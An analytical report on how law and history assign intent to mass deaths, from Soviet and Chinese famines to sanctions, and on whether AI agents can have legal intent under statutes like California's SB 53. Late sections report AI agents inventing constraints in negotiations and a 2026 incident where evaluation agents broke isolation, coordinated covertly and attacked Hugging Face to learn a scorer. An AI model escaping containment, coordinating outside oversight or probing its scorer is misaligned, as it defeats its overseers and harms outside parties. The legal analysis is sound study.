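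Rummel more than doubled his estimate of how many people China's government had murdered, mostly because he changed his mind about Mao Zedong. Specialists have severely criticised the biography's use of sources, which makes it a weak basis for reclassifying 38 million deaths. Rummel's reasoning is also flawed. A ruler who knows that people are starving and does not care has the mental element of knowledge, or perhaps recklessness, but Rummel called that "intentional" without saying that he had lowered the standard. The Chinese economist Mao Yushi, in *Lessons from China's Great Famine*, instead blames "avoidable human mistakes".

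### The Soviet famine of 1931 to 1933

Stalin's government forced peasants into collective farms from 1929 and took their grain to feed cities and pay for imported machinery. After poor harvests in 1931 and 1932, about 5.5 to 8.7 million people died across the Soviet Union. About 3.9 million of them died in Ukraine, by the estimate Anne Applebaum uses. Kazakhstan lost a larger share of its people than Ukraine did.

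In *The Harvest of Sorrow* (1986), Conquest made the classic case that the famine in Ukraine was deliberate. He argued that Moscow set grain quotas Ukraine could not meet, had activists search homes for the last of the food, and kept outside help away. He saw this as an attack on the peasants and on the Ukrainian nation.

R. W. Davies and Wheatcroft studied the same years from Soviet archives and reached a milder conclusion. They think Stalin's team caused the famine through ignorance, over-optimism and a ruthless drive to industrialise. They are certain Stalin did not want it, since he repeatedly cut the grain quotas and export plans and approved some relief. They found no document ordering starvation, but they accept that he "committed a crime of omission" because he never sought grain from abroad.

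*Stalin and the Soviet Famine of 1932-33* (Davies and Wheatcroft, 2006), a reply to the economist Michael Ellman, cites a letter in which Conquest denied believing that Stalin "purposely inflicted" the famine. Conquest told Davies and Wheatcroft he was arguing that Stalin could have prevented the famine once it was imminent but put other Soviet interests first. By then, his position and theirs, supposedly opposites, were quite close.

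Ellman (2007), in *Stalin and the Soviet Famine of 1932–33 Revisited*, agrees that Stalin had no starvation policy when he began collectivisation, and that two good harvests would have prevented a general famine. But he argues that by early 1933 Stalin wanted some of the peasants dead, those he saw as "counter-revolutionaries" and "idlers". In February 1933, with the famine at its height, Stalin told collective farmers that whoever does not work shall not eat. According to a report the next month, rural organisations were applying the slogan literally and letting people perish.

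Ellman also argues from deportation plans. At the start of 1933 the Soviet leadership discussed deporting three million people and soon settled on two million, which the secret police estimated would cost 1.4 billion roubles. By July the plan was down to 550,000. Deaths from hunger soared over the same months, and Ellman suggests that starvation was a cheap substitute for deportation. The timing is consistent with this, but there is little evidence for it. The cost and the protests of Siberian officials can explain why the plan shrank, even if no one decided to let the same people starve instead.

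The other half of Ellman's argument is about what "intent" means. In his account, Davies and Wheatcroft count a death as intended only if causing it was the sole objective. By that definition, a ruler who exported grain to buy machinery would never be killing intentionally, even if he was certain that peasants would starve as a result. Ellman replies that lawyers do not use the word this way. He cites a 1985 test from Britain's House of Lords, under which a jury may infer intent if death was a natural consequence of an act and the defendant foresaw that it would be. In January 1933, Stalin closed the roads out of Ukraine and the North Caucasus to starving peasants. Ellman argues that Stalin must have foreseen what would happen to them, because he ruled a peasant country with a long history of famine.

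English judges have since tightened that test, and in 1998 they required that the defendant foresaw the result as virtually certain. Ellman's point still holds under the stricter test for the closed roads and probably for the exports. He roughly estimates that the ban on leaving caused perhaps 150,000 deaths, that the failure to obtain half a million tonnes of foreign grain caused 1.5 million, and that the exports could have fed more than five million people for a year.

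In *Red Famine* (2017), Applebaum accepts that collectivisation brought hunger to the whole Soviet Union, but argues that Stalin's decisions in the autumn of 1932 turned a general famine into a Ukrainian one. Activists confiscated all kinds of food (not just grain), officials blacklisted villages that missed their quotas, and the party purged Ukrainian leaders and intellectuals at the same time. She thinks this matches genocide as Lemkin first described it. She is more doubtful that it meets the Convention's definition as courts now apply it, since Stalin did not try to kill every Ukrainian and eased the policy in 1933.

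| Historian | What Stalin wanted or knew | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Conquest | Saw the famine coming and put other interests first (his view by 2003) | Conscious abetting of the famine |
| Davies and Wheatcroft | Caused a famine he did not want, and gave too little relief | Crime of omission |
| Ellman | Foresaw the deaths, and wanted some peasants to die | Mass murder and crimes against humanity; genocide only on a loose definition |
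| Applebaum | Used a general famine against Ukraine | Genocide in Lemkin's sense, with a poor fit to the Convention |

Much of this dispute would disappear if everyone used the terms of the Model Penal Code, which distinguishes purpose from knowledge. Davies and Wheatcroft deny purpose, and Ellman's case for murder requires only knowledge, so both sides can be right about the exports. The same is true of the difference between Conquest's letter and the position of his former opponents. Better archives would not resolve these differences, because they are about terms.

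The remaining disagreement is about evidence. Ellman thinks Stalin wanted certain peasants to starve, and Davies and Wheatcroft do not. Applebaum thinks he singled out Ukraine for political and national reasons. New documents could change the answer to either question. Ellman rightly warns that the failure to find an order proves little, because Soviet leaders destroyed files, but it doesn't prove that one existed.

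Whether the famine in Ukraine was genocide depends on both the definition and the evidence. Bilinsky, a political scientist who argued that it was, thought it reasonable that the scholars Frank Chalk and Kurt Jonassohn had denied this in 1986, because their definition required an intent to destroy a whole group and the Soviet archives were still closed. The archives later opened, but Chalk and Jonassohn's definition would still have excluded Ukraine, where very roughly nine in ten people survived. The Genocide Convention also covers intent to destroy a group "in part", but Ellman notes that judges want the target to have been a distinct part of the group. He regards the Kazakh deaths as an example of "negligent genocide", which the Convention does not cover.

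The Volokh Conspiracy's *The International Law of Genocide and the Soviet Terror Famine* objects that none of this should affect how seriously people take the crime. It argues that if Stalin killed millions for economic reasons, he was no less wicked than if he had killed them for ethnic ones. This is persuasive as an argument about motive, but it assumes that the deaths were murder, which Davies and Wheatcroft dispute.

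### Bengal in 1943

Up to three million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943, under British rule, and no serious historian claims that the British government intended to starve them. Japan's conquest of Burma had cut off rice imports from there, and a cyclone had damaged the winter crop. The authorities had removed boats and rice stocks from the coast in case Japan invaded, and other Indian provinces stopped selling their surplus. Britain's War Cabinet repeatedly turned down requests for enough ships to bring in grain.

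The economist Amartya Sen used Bengal to show that people can starve without a great shortage of food. He calculated that supply in 1943 was only about 5 percent below the average of the previous five years, and higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. Wartime spending had pushed the price of rice beyond what farm labourers could pay. Sen called this a failure of entitlements, meaning that the poor had lost any lawful means of obtaining food. *Amartya Sen's entitlement thesis muddied by history of China's Great Famine* (Biofortified, 2010), a review of Dikötter's book, objects that the theory explains famines under governments that intervene too little better than famines under governments that seize grain. The objection is fair for China but does not weaken Sen's account of Bengal.

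The Bengal famine would be hard to count at all under Rummel's and Valentino's definitions. In Marcus's scheme it falls between the second and third degrees, depending on which causes are emphasised, though the death toll is the same either way. Emphasising the confiscated boats and the inflation supports the view that the government helped to cause the famine and carried on with its policies. Emphasis on the cyclone and the refused ships instead suggests indifference to a disaster that had other causes. Churchill's defenders add that Britain needed the ships for the war, which would make the risk easier to justify.

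### Aid cuts and sanctions

Researchers now publish such estimates while the policy is still in force. In July 2025, Cavalcanti, Rasella and colleagues published *Evaluating the impact of two decades of USAID interventions and projecting the effects of defunding on mortality up to 2030* in *The Lancet*. They compared death rates in 133 countries and territories from 2001 to 2021 by how much each received per person from USAID, the American aid agency. After adjusting for income, health care and other differences, they found that high funding was associated with 15 percent fewer deaths overall and 32 percent fewer among children under five. They estimated that the funding prevented about 92 million deaths over the 21 years.

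They then simulated the years to 2030 twice, once with funding at its 2023 level and once with the cuts the Trump administration had announced, which cancelled 83 percent of programmes. The second simulation produced about 14 million more deaths (uncertainty range 8.5 million to 19.7 million), including those of 4.5 million young children.

The result depends on whether USAID's money caused the lower death rates. Countries that attract American aid often attract other donors too, and may have governments that are better at running clinics. The projection also assumes that nobody replaces the lost money. Charles Kenny and Justin Sandefur of the Center for Global Development, a Washington research institute, instead added up the lives saved by each programme. They estimated that American aid was saving roughly 3.3 million lives a year, somewhat below the 4.4 million implied by the *Lancet*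 figure. The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, told Congress in May 2025 that nobody had died because of the cuts.

The same problem is harder to solve for sanctions, since governments usually impose them on countries already in trouble. In *Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality* (*The Lancet Global Health*), Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot (2025) studied 152 countries from 1971 to 2021. They weighted the countries without sanctions to resemble those with them, and checked whether death rates had started to rise before the sanctions began. They attribute about 564,000 deaths a year (range 368,000 to 761,000) to sanctions that states impose without the United Nations, which is similar to the toll of armed conflict. Young children account for about half of the deaths.

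They found no clear effect for UN sanctions. This may be because the UN designs its sanctions with more care for civilians, or because the statistical methods still count some effects of war and misrule as effects of sanctions. Two of them work at the Center for Economic and Policy Research, which has long opposed broad sanctions, but readers can still check the method.

Neither study contains a claim that anyone wanted these people to die, and an excess-death estimate could not establish that. But the studies may affect what officials can later claim about what they knew. A minister who reads a credible projection of millions of deaths and continues the policy is aware of a risk he might otherwise have missed. If he considers the projection and honestly rejects it, he may be wrong without being reckless, so the quality of the method matters for judging his guilt as well as the estimate.

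### The Brazilian pandemic inquiry

A Brazilian Senate committee of inquiry tried to classify deaths from a policy that had only just ended. It accused President Jair Bolsonaro's government of letting Covid-19 spread in pursuit of herd immunity, delaying vaccine purchases and promoting drugs that did not work. More than 600,000 Brazilians had died of Covid-19 by the time the committee finished in October 2021.

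The number of deaths to blame on the government depended on which countries Brazil was compared with. The epidemiologist Pedro Hallal told the senators that if Brazil had matched the world's average death rate, four in five of its deaths would not have occurred, or about 400,000 of the 500,000 at the time. But Brazil differs from the average country in the age of its population, crowding and how completely it records deaths, and a comparison with its neighbours would have given a different figure.

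A draft of the final report recommended charging Bolsonaro with homicide and the genocide of Indigenous peoples, whom the virus had hit hard. Several senators, including the chairman, Omar Aziz, thought the evidence would not support a genocide charge. The committee dropped both charges just before it presented the report. It kept the charge of crimes against humanity and added a charge under Brazil's penal code of causing an epidemic that results in death. On 26 October 2021, the committee approved the report by seven votes to four, recommending nine charges against the president.

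Bolsonaro denied any guilt and called the inquiry political. The Senate could only recommend charges. In 2022, federal prosecutors asked the Supreme Court to shelve most of the resulting investigations, but in September 2025 Justice Flávio Dino ordered the police to investigate further.

Dropping the genocide charge removed the need to prove that Bolsonaro wanted to destroy Indigenous peoples, but it did not change estimates of the deaths. The senators kept the charge of crimes against humanity, which included extermination, which requires at least knowledge that people will die. The evidence of ignored warnings fits recklessness better than knowledge. Brazilian law can treat consciously accepting deaths as intent, so prosecutors might have had an easier case under ordinary homicide law than for extermination.

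### Social murder

Friedrich Engels argued that deaths could be murder without an individual murderer. *The Condition of the Working Class in England* (1845) describes factory districts where bad air, hunger and overwork killed people young. Engels wrote that if one man injures another, knowing the wound will be fatal, everyone calls it murder. He argued that society also commits murder when it puts thousands of workers in conditions where they must die early, knows this and leaves those conditions in place. Nobody sees the murderer, he wrote, because the offence is "more one of omission than of commission". He called this social murder, a phrase he took from English workers.

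The term "social murder" has returned to use in public health. In February 2021, Kamran Abbasi, the editor of the *BMJ*, asked whether it described governments that had let Covid-19 spread among people already vulnerable because of poverty. Other writers have applied it to welfare cuts and the Grenfell Tower fire in London.

Engels's account covers a case that intent-based definitions leave out. A government can know for decades that a policy shortens lives, even though nobody involved wants anyone to die. Engels still included a mental element. He insisted that society knows, and he was writing after years of official reports on factories and slums.

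The main objection is that the phrase equates failing to save people with killing them. Most people think a man who pushes a child into a river has done something worse than one who walks past a drowning child, even if both foresee the death. If the two were equivalent, every government that funded roads when vaccines would have saved more lives would be guilty of murder, and so would its voters. Another objection is that society cannot stand trial. Engels accepted that everybody and nobody was the murderer, so a prosecutor would have no one to charge, although the phrase can still be used to accuse a social order.

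The objection is weaker against the factories Engels described than against some modern uses of his phrase, because the factory owners set the hours and rented out the cellars. The cuts to American aid fall somewhere in between. Suppose a woman in Mozambique takes HIV drugs from an American programme, and the programme closes. The United States did not infect her, and it may have had no legal duty to treat her. But she had relied on those drugs, perhaps instead of seeking others, and stopping them leaves her worse off than she was the month before. It is much harder to say that the United States killed a woman who died of the same disease, for lack of the same drugs, in a country that never received American aid.

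## Can an AI system have intent in a sense the law can use?

Historians can read Stalin's letters to learn what he intended. When an AI system chooses an action that kills people, its developers may have left thousands of pages about the system that never mention that action, because nobody planned it. If the law requires intent, courts must then either find it in the system itself or accept a lesser fault in a person.

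The problem grows as AI agents improve. *Law-Following AI* (2025), a law review article, defines AI agents as systems that can do computer work as competently as human experts, and predicts that they will increasingly be able to do things that would be illegal if people did them. Some recent statutes contain an "if committed by a human" clause, so a court may have to decide what mental element a machine's conduct shows.

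Some writers deny that AI systems have intentions and would judge the people behind them by how carefully they acted. Others define intent precisely enough for an engineer to test an algorithm for it. More recently, a few treat intent as something that comes in degrees and that developers control through design.

### Risky agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin argue that today's AI programs lack intentions in the human sense. They worry that a company could escape liability by having a program do what its employees are not legally allowed to do. To prevent this, they would use objective standards, which compare conduct with that of a reasonable person, regardless of what the defendant was thinking.

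Ayres and Balkin propose two rules. A court should presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where the law would require purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a person, the court should instead consider whether the people who designed, maintained and ran the program acted reasonably. If a chatbot invented crimes and attributed them to a real person, Ayres and Balkin would treat it like a badly designed product, and its makers would be liable for negligence in designing and training it.

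They argue that the law considers what people were thinking mainly to protect their liberty. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors in threat cases to show that the speaker had some understanding that his statements were threatening, because otherwise people would censor themselves. A program has no liberty to protect and cannot censor itself out of fear.

This is convincing about programs, but a court would be punishing their developers, who do have liberty and can be scared away from useful work. An engineer facing prison has the same claim to a subjective test as the dam operator. Ayres and Balkin apply their rules to defamation and copyright, where the defendant usually pays money, and the argument is much stronger there. (The liability rules that others have built on it are a separate matter.)

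The presumption also stretches the word "intend" beyond its ordinary meaning. A crash is a foreseeable result of driving fast in fog, but most people would call the driver careless. If a self-driving car caused the same crash, it would count as intended under the presumption. If a legislature wrote this presumption into an intent-based definition of mass harm, the law would treat nearly every foreseeable AI accident as deliberate.

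In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) cite Ayres and Balkin as an example of what they call "metaphysical denial". Gervais and Nay argue that legal intent has never described anyone's mental state. Courts have enforced a contract against a man who said he signed it as a joke, and they convict companies, which have no minds. On this view, a court could treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for one legal purpose and not for another. Ayres and Balkin are also willing to ascribe intent to a program, and Gervais and Nay also place responsibility on people and companies, so the two pairs disagree more about vocabulary than about who should be liable.

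### Intent defined for algorithms

The computer scientist Hal Ashton thinks courts will need something more exact. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, starts from English and American criminal law and defines several kinds of intent in terms that an engineer could check:

- A system directly intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, could observe or infer the result, and foresaw that its action could cause it. It must also have an aim. The aim is explicit if the system wants the result, and implicit if the system had another option that it expected to be less likely to cause the result.
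- It also directly intends any intermediate step that is necessary for a result it intends.
- It obliquely intends a side effect if, by its own estimate when it acts, the side effect is almost certain to follow from the action, or from the action together with the result it is aiming at.
- It has ulterior intent if it is already committed to a future action and can foresee circumstances in which it would take that action with direct or oblique intent.

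The second half of the definition of oblique intent covers plans that may fail. For example, a man plants a bomb on an airliner to collect the insurance on the plane, knowing that the bomb may well not go off. He has a fair defence under the Model Penal Code's definition of knowledge, because he can say he was far from certain that anyone would die. But under Ashton's definition, he obliquely intends the deaths because they are almost certain if his plan works.

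Ulterior intent matters for systems that follow fixed rules. If a program that controls a power grid will cut off a hospital whenever demand passes a set limit, and it can predict that patients will die, it has that intent from the day it is installed. Ashton notes that deploying such a system might already be a criminal attempt, which he compares to "pre-crime".

His definitions apply only to agents that can predict the results of their actions and prefer some of those results. That seems to exclude programs that learn by trial and error and then look up the action that has worked best in a given situation. Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, argue that such programs can still have intent, since people often act intentionally out of habit. They rely on a definition by the legal philosopher Antony Duff that doesn't require a plan: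 a person intends a result if he wants it, believes his act might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. They also raise the awkward comparison with sleepwalkers, whom courts have acquitted because they were unaware of what they were doing.

### Two roads to a port

Other researchers hold that, roughly, an agent intended an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action made no difference to that outcome. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) turned this into a mathematical test, which *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) later refined. To apply the test, one supposes that the outcome would happen whatever the agent did. If some other action then becomes at least as good for the agent, the outcome was part of its reason for acting.

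A hypothetical system sends a driverless lorry to a port. The system earns 100 points for a delivery and loses points for fuel and time. Five people are repairing the shorter road. The system correctly predicts that the lorry will kill them if it goes that way, but its developers gave deaths no weight in the score.

| Option | Delivery | Cost | Deaths | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short road | 100 | 10 | 5 | 90 |
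| Long road | 100 | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| Stay in the depot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The system takes the short road. We can test whether it intended to deliver the cargo by asking what it would do if the cargo were going to reach the port anyway. Staying in the depot would then score 100, more than the short road's 90, so the system would stay. This means it intended the delivery. We can test whether it intended the deaths by asking what it would do if the five workers were going to die whichever option it chose. The scores would still be 90, 70 and 0, and the system would still take the short road, so it did not intend to kill anyone.

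In another version of the example, five guards replace the workers. They will stop the lorry unless the system kills them, and attacking them takes another 5 points off the score. Attacking scores 85. Taking the short road without attacking scores −10, because the lorry burns fuel and never arrives. If the guards were going to die anyway, driving through without attacking would score 90, so the system would not attack. This time the system intended the deaths, as a means of getting the lorry through.

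In both versions the system kills five people to save fuel and time. The counterfactual test identifies purpose but not knowledge, as Ashton complains. A court applying the Model Penal Code would convict a human driver of murder in either version.

| Version | Counterfactual test | Ashton's oblique intent | The Code, for a human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deaths are a side effect | Not intended | Yes | Knowledge |
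| The deaths clear the road | Intended | Not needed, since the intent is direct | Purpose |
| The short road has a one-in-five chance of killing the workers | Not intended | No | Recklessness, if the risk was unjustified |

Ashton's own definition has the opposite fault. The long road was less likely to kill anyone, so under the implicit-aim clause the system directly intended the deaths in every row, including the last. By the same reasoning, someone who drives to work when the train is safer directly intends to run people over. Ashton defends the clause as a description of how courts infer intent from conduct, and gives the example of a man who fires a loaded gun at someone's head. The clause works better as a rule of evidence than as part of the definition.

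The counterfactual test also depends on which alternatives it includes. If the long road is the only alternative, then under the test the system intended only to save 20 points, not to deliver the cargo, because both roads lead to the port. Lawyers on each side would therefore argue about which alternatives to include before they argued about the scores.

A simple version of the test also fails when an act has several outcomes that would each be reason enough to do it. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, Louis plants a bomb under a lunch table and gains 50 points from the death of each of the two people eating there. If either were going to die anyway, he would still plant the bomb to kill the other, so under the simple test he intended neither death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner solve this by looking for the smallest set of outcomes that together explain the act. Louis would not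 plant the bomb if both people were going to die anyway, so he intended both deaths.

The scores can also be evidence of what the developers knew. If they deduct 3 points for each death, the short road scores 75, which is still higher than the long road's score. The lorry will take the long road only if they deduct more than 4 points per death. An engineer who sees these figures in a simulation, leaves the penalty at 3 and releases the system is practically certain that five people will die. A prosecutor could accuse her of murder without proving anything about the machine's intent.

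Small risks are harder to classify. If each trip has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing someone, a death on any one trip is far from practically certain. But over 5,000 trips the chance of at least one death is above 99 percent, so the company is practically certain that its lorries will kill. The same is true of any large haulage firm with human drivers, and nobody calls its directors murderers. Their guilt depends on whether the risk was justified, which has to be judged against a standard outside the system. Ashton thinks this need for an outside standard makes recklessness harder for a programmer to prevent than intended harm.

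### What a language model may not supply

The lorry system's intent is easy to judge because its preferences are written in a table. A large language model, which produces text and actions by continuing a prompt, has no such table for a lawyer to inspect. Ward and colleagues therefore also define intent by behaviour alone. Under this definition, an agent intends an outcome if it would act differently were that outcome guaranteed in the real environment. They prove that this definition matches the agent's actual reasons if the agent always chooses the best action, however the environment changes, and switches actions only when it gains by doing so.

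That can work well in a simple video game. Researchers trained a program to collect a coin that was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin right in front of the program, it ignored the coin and ran to the end, so it had never intended to get the coin. A program trained with the coin in many different places did change course, so getting the coin was part of its reason for acting.

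With language models, the researcher usually has to set the outcome by adding a sentence to the prompt, and that sentence may change more than the outcome. Ward and colleagues tried this on GPT-4, which is now several generations old. When a user who feared he was having a heart attack asked about taking aspirin, the model told him to call for help instead. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it advised him to take the aspirin. The researchers concluded that the model had intended to get him an ambulance, which seems right.

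In another case, however, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test shows that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. A more likely explanation is that the extra sentence made the request look more dangerous. A newer model might handle both requests better, but a researcher would still have to separate the effect of the outcome from the effect of the wording.

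A model can also act differently when given the same prompt again. Suppose a model chooses the short road in 70 of 100 runs, and in 66 of 100 when the prompt adds that the workers will die anyway. A difference of four runs could easily be chance, so an investigator would need many more runs to infer anything about the model's reasons. Even then, the result would describe a tendency, while a criminal charge concerns a specific act.

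If a developer has kept the exact model, its instructions and the record of what it had seen, an expert could restart thousands of copies just before the fatal decision, change the circumstances, and see whether they still made it. Historians cannot rerun the winter of 1932 with the grain exports guaranteed to see whether Stalin would still have closed the roads. The results would be better evidence of intent than most murder trials have, provided that the copies did not respond to signs that they were in a test.

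### Measuring goals and degrees of intent

Gervais and Nay looked for signs of intent in AI agents. They told an agent to build a working server with a login system, then sabotaged its work with failures such as missing software, blocked files and corrupted settings. In fifty trials it never switched goals, even when it gave up. It finished more often when all four kinds of failure occurred together than when the sabotage was mild, apparently because it then abandoned the failing approach altogether. In a hundred simulated negotiations over a software licence, agents also invented budget limits and costs that were not in their instructions.

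Criminal courts often infer purpose when someone adapts to obstacles and keeps going, so the comparison is reasonable. But the trials varied the obstacles and not whether the agent already had its server, so they measured persistence without applying the counterfactual test. Persistence at an assigned task also doesn't show how an agent would treat people who stood in its way. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, designed and ran the experiments and made the preliminary evaluation with little human steering. Gervais and Nay offer this as further evidence of autonomy, but it is also a reason for someone else to repeat the work.

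*Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, May 2026) proposes a way to measure "functional intentionality", meaning behaviour organised as if the system had intent, without any claim about consciousness. Evaluators would give a system 0 to 4 points on each of five dimensions: purpose, foresight, volition (starting things without a prompt), commitment over time, and coherence. The average would place the system at one of five levels. A hypothetical program that drafts and revises contracts with little supervision scores about 3.0, the second-highest level. The remedy would be to require a lawyer's approval for important clauses or to limit what the program remembers between drafts.

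They call it a proposal, not a validated benchmark, and averaging the scores makes it hard to use in court. A system that scores 0 for foresight and full marks on everything else averages 3.2, as does a system that scores 4 for foresight and 3 on everything else. Both get the same level, but the first cannot foresee what its actions will cause, while the second could satisfy a requirement of knowledge. A court would need the separate scores, as well as evidence about the particular act.

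The levels make more sense for deciding how closely to supervise a system before anything goes wrong. Chiappetta and Mahari point out, as the other writers mostly don't, that developers choose how much memory, planning and freedom to give a system, so they partly choose how purposefully it will behave. However, they also suggest limiting planning to reduce foresight, which could lower a system's score while making it more likely to cause an accident.

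### The Hugging Face breach

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed an attack on its systems. Four days later OpenAI found that a swarm of its own agents had probably carried out the attack between 11 and 13 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). The agents had been taking part in an evaluation of their cyber skills.

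METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* on 26 August 2026. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR had to infer the agents' aims from what they did, how they reasoned and how they worked together. It concluded that they seemed mainly motivated by learning how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than by stealing the answers.

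Courts draw this kind of inference about people, and it has familiar weaknesses. An agent's written reasoning, like a defendant's diary, may be incomplete or leave out the real cause of the agent's actions. Some of the 700 agents may also have helped without sharing the others' aim, as General Krstić did at Srebrenica.

Investigators could use the counterfactual test to check METR's conclusion. They could rerun the agents in a sealed copy of the environment, telling some how the scorer works and giving others the answers. If the agents told about the scorer leave the simulated Hugging Face alone, the original agents probably broke in to learn how the scorer works. If those told about the scorer still break in but those given the answers do not, METR was probably wrong.

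If METR was right, the agents directly intended the break-in under Ashton's rule about intermediate steps, provided they could not learn about the scorer without breaking in. Any harm to Hugging Face or its users would have been a side effect, which the agents obliquely intended only if they were nearly certain it would happen.

### Whose intent could a prosecutor prove?

A prosecutor still could not charge the agents, because they are not legal persons. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes the economist Shruti Rajagopalan, who argues that corporations, Hindu idols and other nonhuman legal persons have always acted through human officeholders, whom the law can question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent sometimes has no identifiable human in that role. These agents had a known operator, so the difficulty is proving what someone at OpenAI intended.

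Showing that the agents meant to break in would not make anyone at OpenAI their accomplice. Ashton explains that an accomplice's guilt depends on someone else's crime, and an AI system cannot commit a crime. Its intent could still be evidence of what its owner knew.

The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorization. OpenAI's staff presumably wanted the agents to attack the targets in the evaluation. But they assumed the agents were isolated, and unless someone knew otherwise, nobody there intended the access to Hugging Face. Carelessness about the isolation would not meet the statute's requirement of intent.

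A prosecutor might charge the company instead. American courts attribute employees' conduct and intent to their employer and have sometimes combined what different employees knew. But combining what the staff knew about weak isolation does not establish an intent to enter Hugging Face. That intent would have to come from the agents, and a court would have to accept something like Ashton's definitions and treat the agents as if they were employees. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes a legal fiction for tracing culpability through AI systems, but judges are reluctant to create new crimes by analogy, so a legislature would probably have to act first.

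Suppose a similar breach had shut down a hospital network and killed 300 patients. The agents' target would still have been the scorer. A prosecutor could not prove murder by purpose or knowledge unless someone at the company had been practically certain of the deaths. For manslaughter, the prosecutor would have to show that someone there was reckless. The best evidence would be ordinary documents, such as a warning about the isolation, a record of an earlier escape, or a request for more time that a manager refused.

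Gervais and Nay, writing before the breach, expected recklessness to become the natural charge, because each published test of persistent agents makes it harder for a developer to plead ignorance. They add that a company that declines to test its systems may be guilty of wilful blindness. Under the Model Penal Code, wilful blindness could establish that the company knew of a gap in the isolation, but not that it knew people would die. The Hugging Face case also complicates their advice, since OpenAI was testing its agents when they broke out, and a jury would have to judge how safely the company ran the test.

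If nobody at the company had recognised the danger, the only remaining charge would be negligent homicide. Before July 2026, a defence lawyer could have argued that hundreds of supposedly isolated agents joining an attack on an outside company was too strange to foresee. That argument will be much harder to make for a developer who runs the same kind of evaluation today.

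## Where does intent enter the definitions of catastrophic AI harm?

Most American definitions of catastrophic AI harm set a minimum number of deaths and list the ways the deaths must come about. The minimum does not depend on anyone's state of mind, but one of the listed ways usually refers to crimes such as murder, which require a particular mental state.

A definition's reference to intent can determine whether it covers an accident. In a hypothetical case, a frontier model handles the drug orders for a network of hospitals, and no nurse or pharmacist reviews them. One night it reads micrograms as milligrams in a batch of orders for a strong painkiller. Patients receive a thousand times the prescribed dose, and 200 of them die before morning.

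### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that train general-purpose models with more than 10^26 operations. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on such a model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also arise from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

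- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- engages in conduct, without meaningful human oversight, that is either a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The hospital deaths easily exceed the threshold, whatever the model, the hospital or the developer intended. The word "foreseeable" adds a condition about the developer, but a risk can be foreseeable even if nobody at the company foresaw it. If a company sells a model for medical work, dosing errors are highly foreseeable. The developer might have a better defence if the hospital's own software had displayed the wrong unit, because the Act excludes harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

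The Act doesn't define "incident". One error on one night looks like a single incident, even if the patients were in several hospitals. The developer might argue, though, that each order was a separate incident. If the same error killed one patient a week, it would take almost four years to kill 200, and perhaps no single incident would have more than 50 victims.

The case depends on the second item in the list, specifically on whether the deaths "would constitute the crime of murder", because the model gave nobody a weapon and did not evade anyone's control. The hospital had handed the orders over to it and could have switched it off.

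California defines murder as an unlawful killing with malice aforethought. Malice includes both intent to kill and conscious disregard for human life, so some reckless killings are murder in California, as they are under the Model Penal Code. SB 53's list does not include manslaughter. If a person's careless conduct would be only manslaughter, then however many people die, the same conduct by a model does not meet this part of the definition.

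Several duties in the Act depend on its definition of catastrophic risk, although the Act punishes nobody for the deaths themselves. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summaries of its risk assessments. Developers must report to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. A large developer that fails to publish, report or follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

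The definition also affects whistleblowers. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing these risks if they warn the authorities that their company has broken the Act, or that its activities endanger the public through a catastrophic risk. If one of these employees reports that the hospital model confuses units and the company fires her, her protection under SB 53 may depend on whether a death caused by that error can count as murder. California's general whistleblower law might still help her, but it mainly covers reports of lawbreaking.

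### Conduct alone, or a mental state by analogy?

A court could read the "if committed by a human" clause as referring only to outward conduct. The model caused the 200 hospital deaths, which is the physical part of murder, and the court would ignore the mental part because no human was acting. The deaths would then count as catastrophic.

Some of SB 53's other provisions support this reading. The legislature's findings mention both "malfunctions" and malicious uses as sources of catastrophic risk, and a malfunction is unintended. The Act also directs courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes. If the clause required a real mental state and AI systems turned out not to have any, the references to murder, assault, extortion and theft would never apply.

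Without its mental element, murder is just causing death. The threshold already counts deaths, so a reference to murder would add very little, and the legislature could have written "homicide" if it had meant every unlawful killing. The problem is worse for theft, because a model that sent a payment to the wrong account would count as committing theft, even though a bank clerk who made the same mistake would not.

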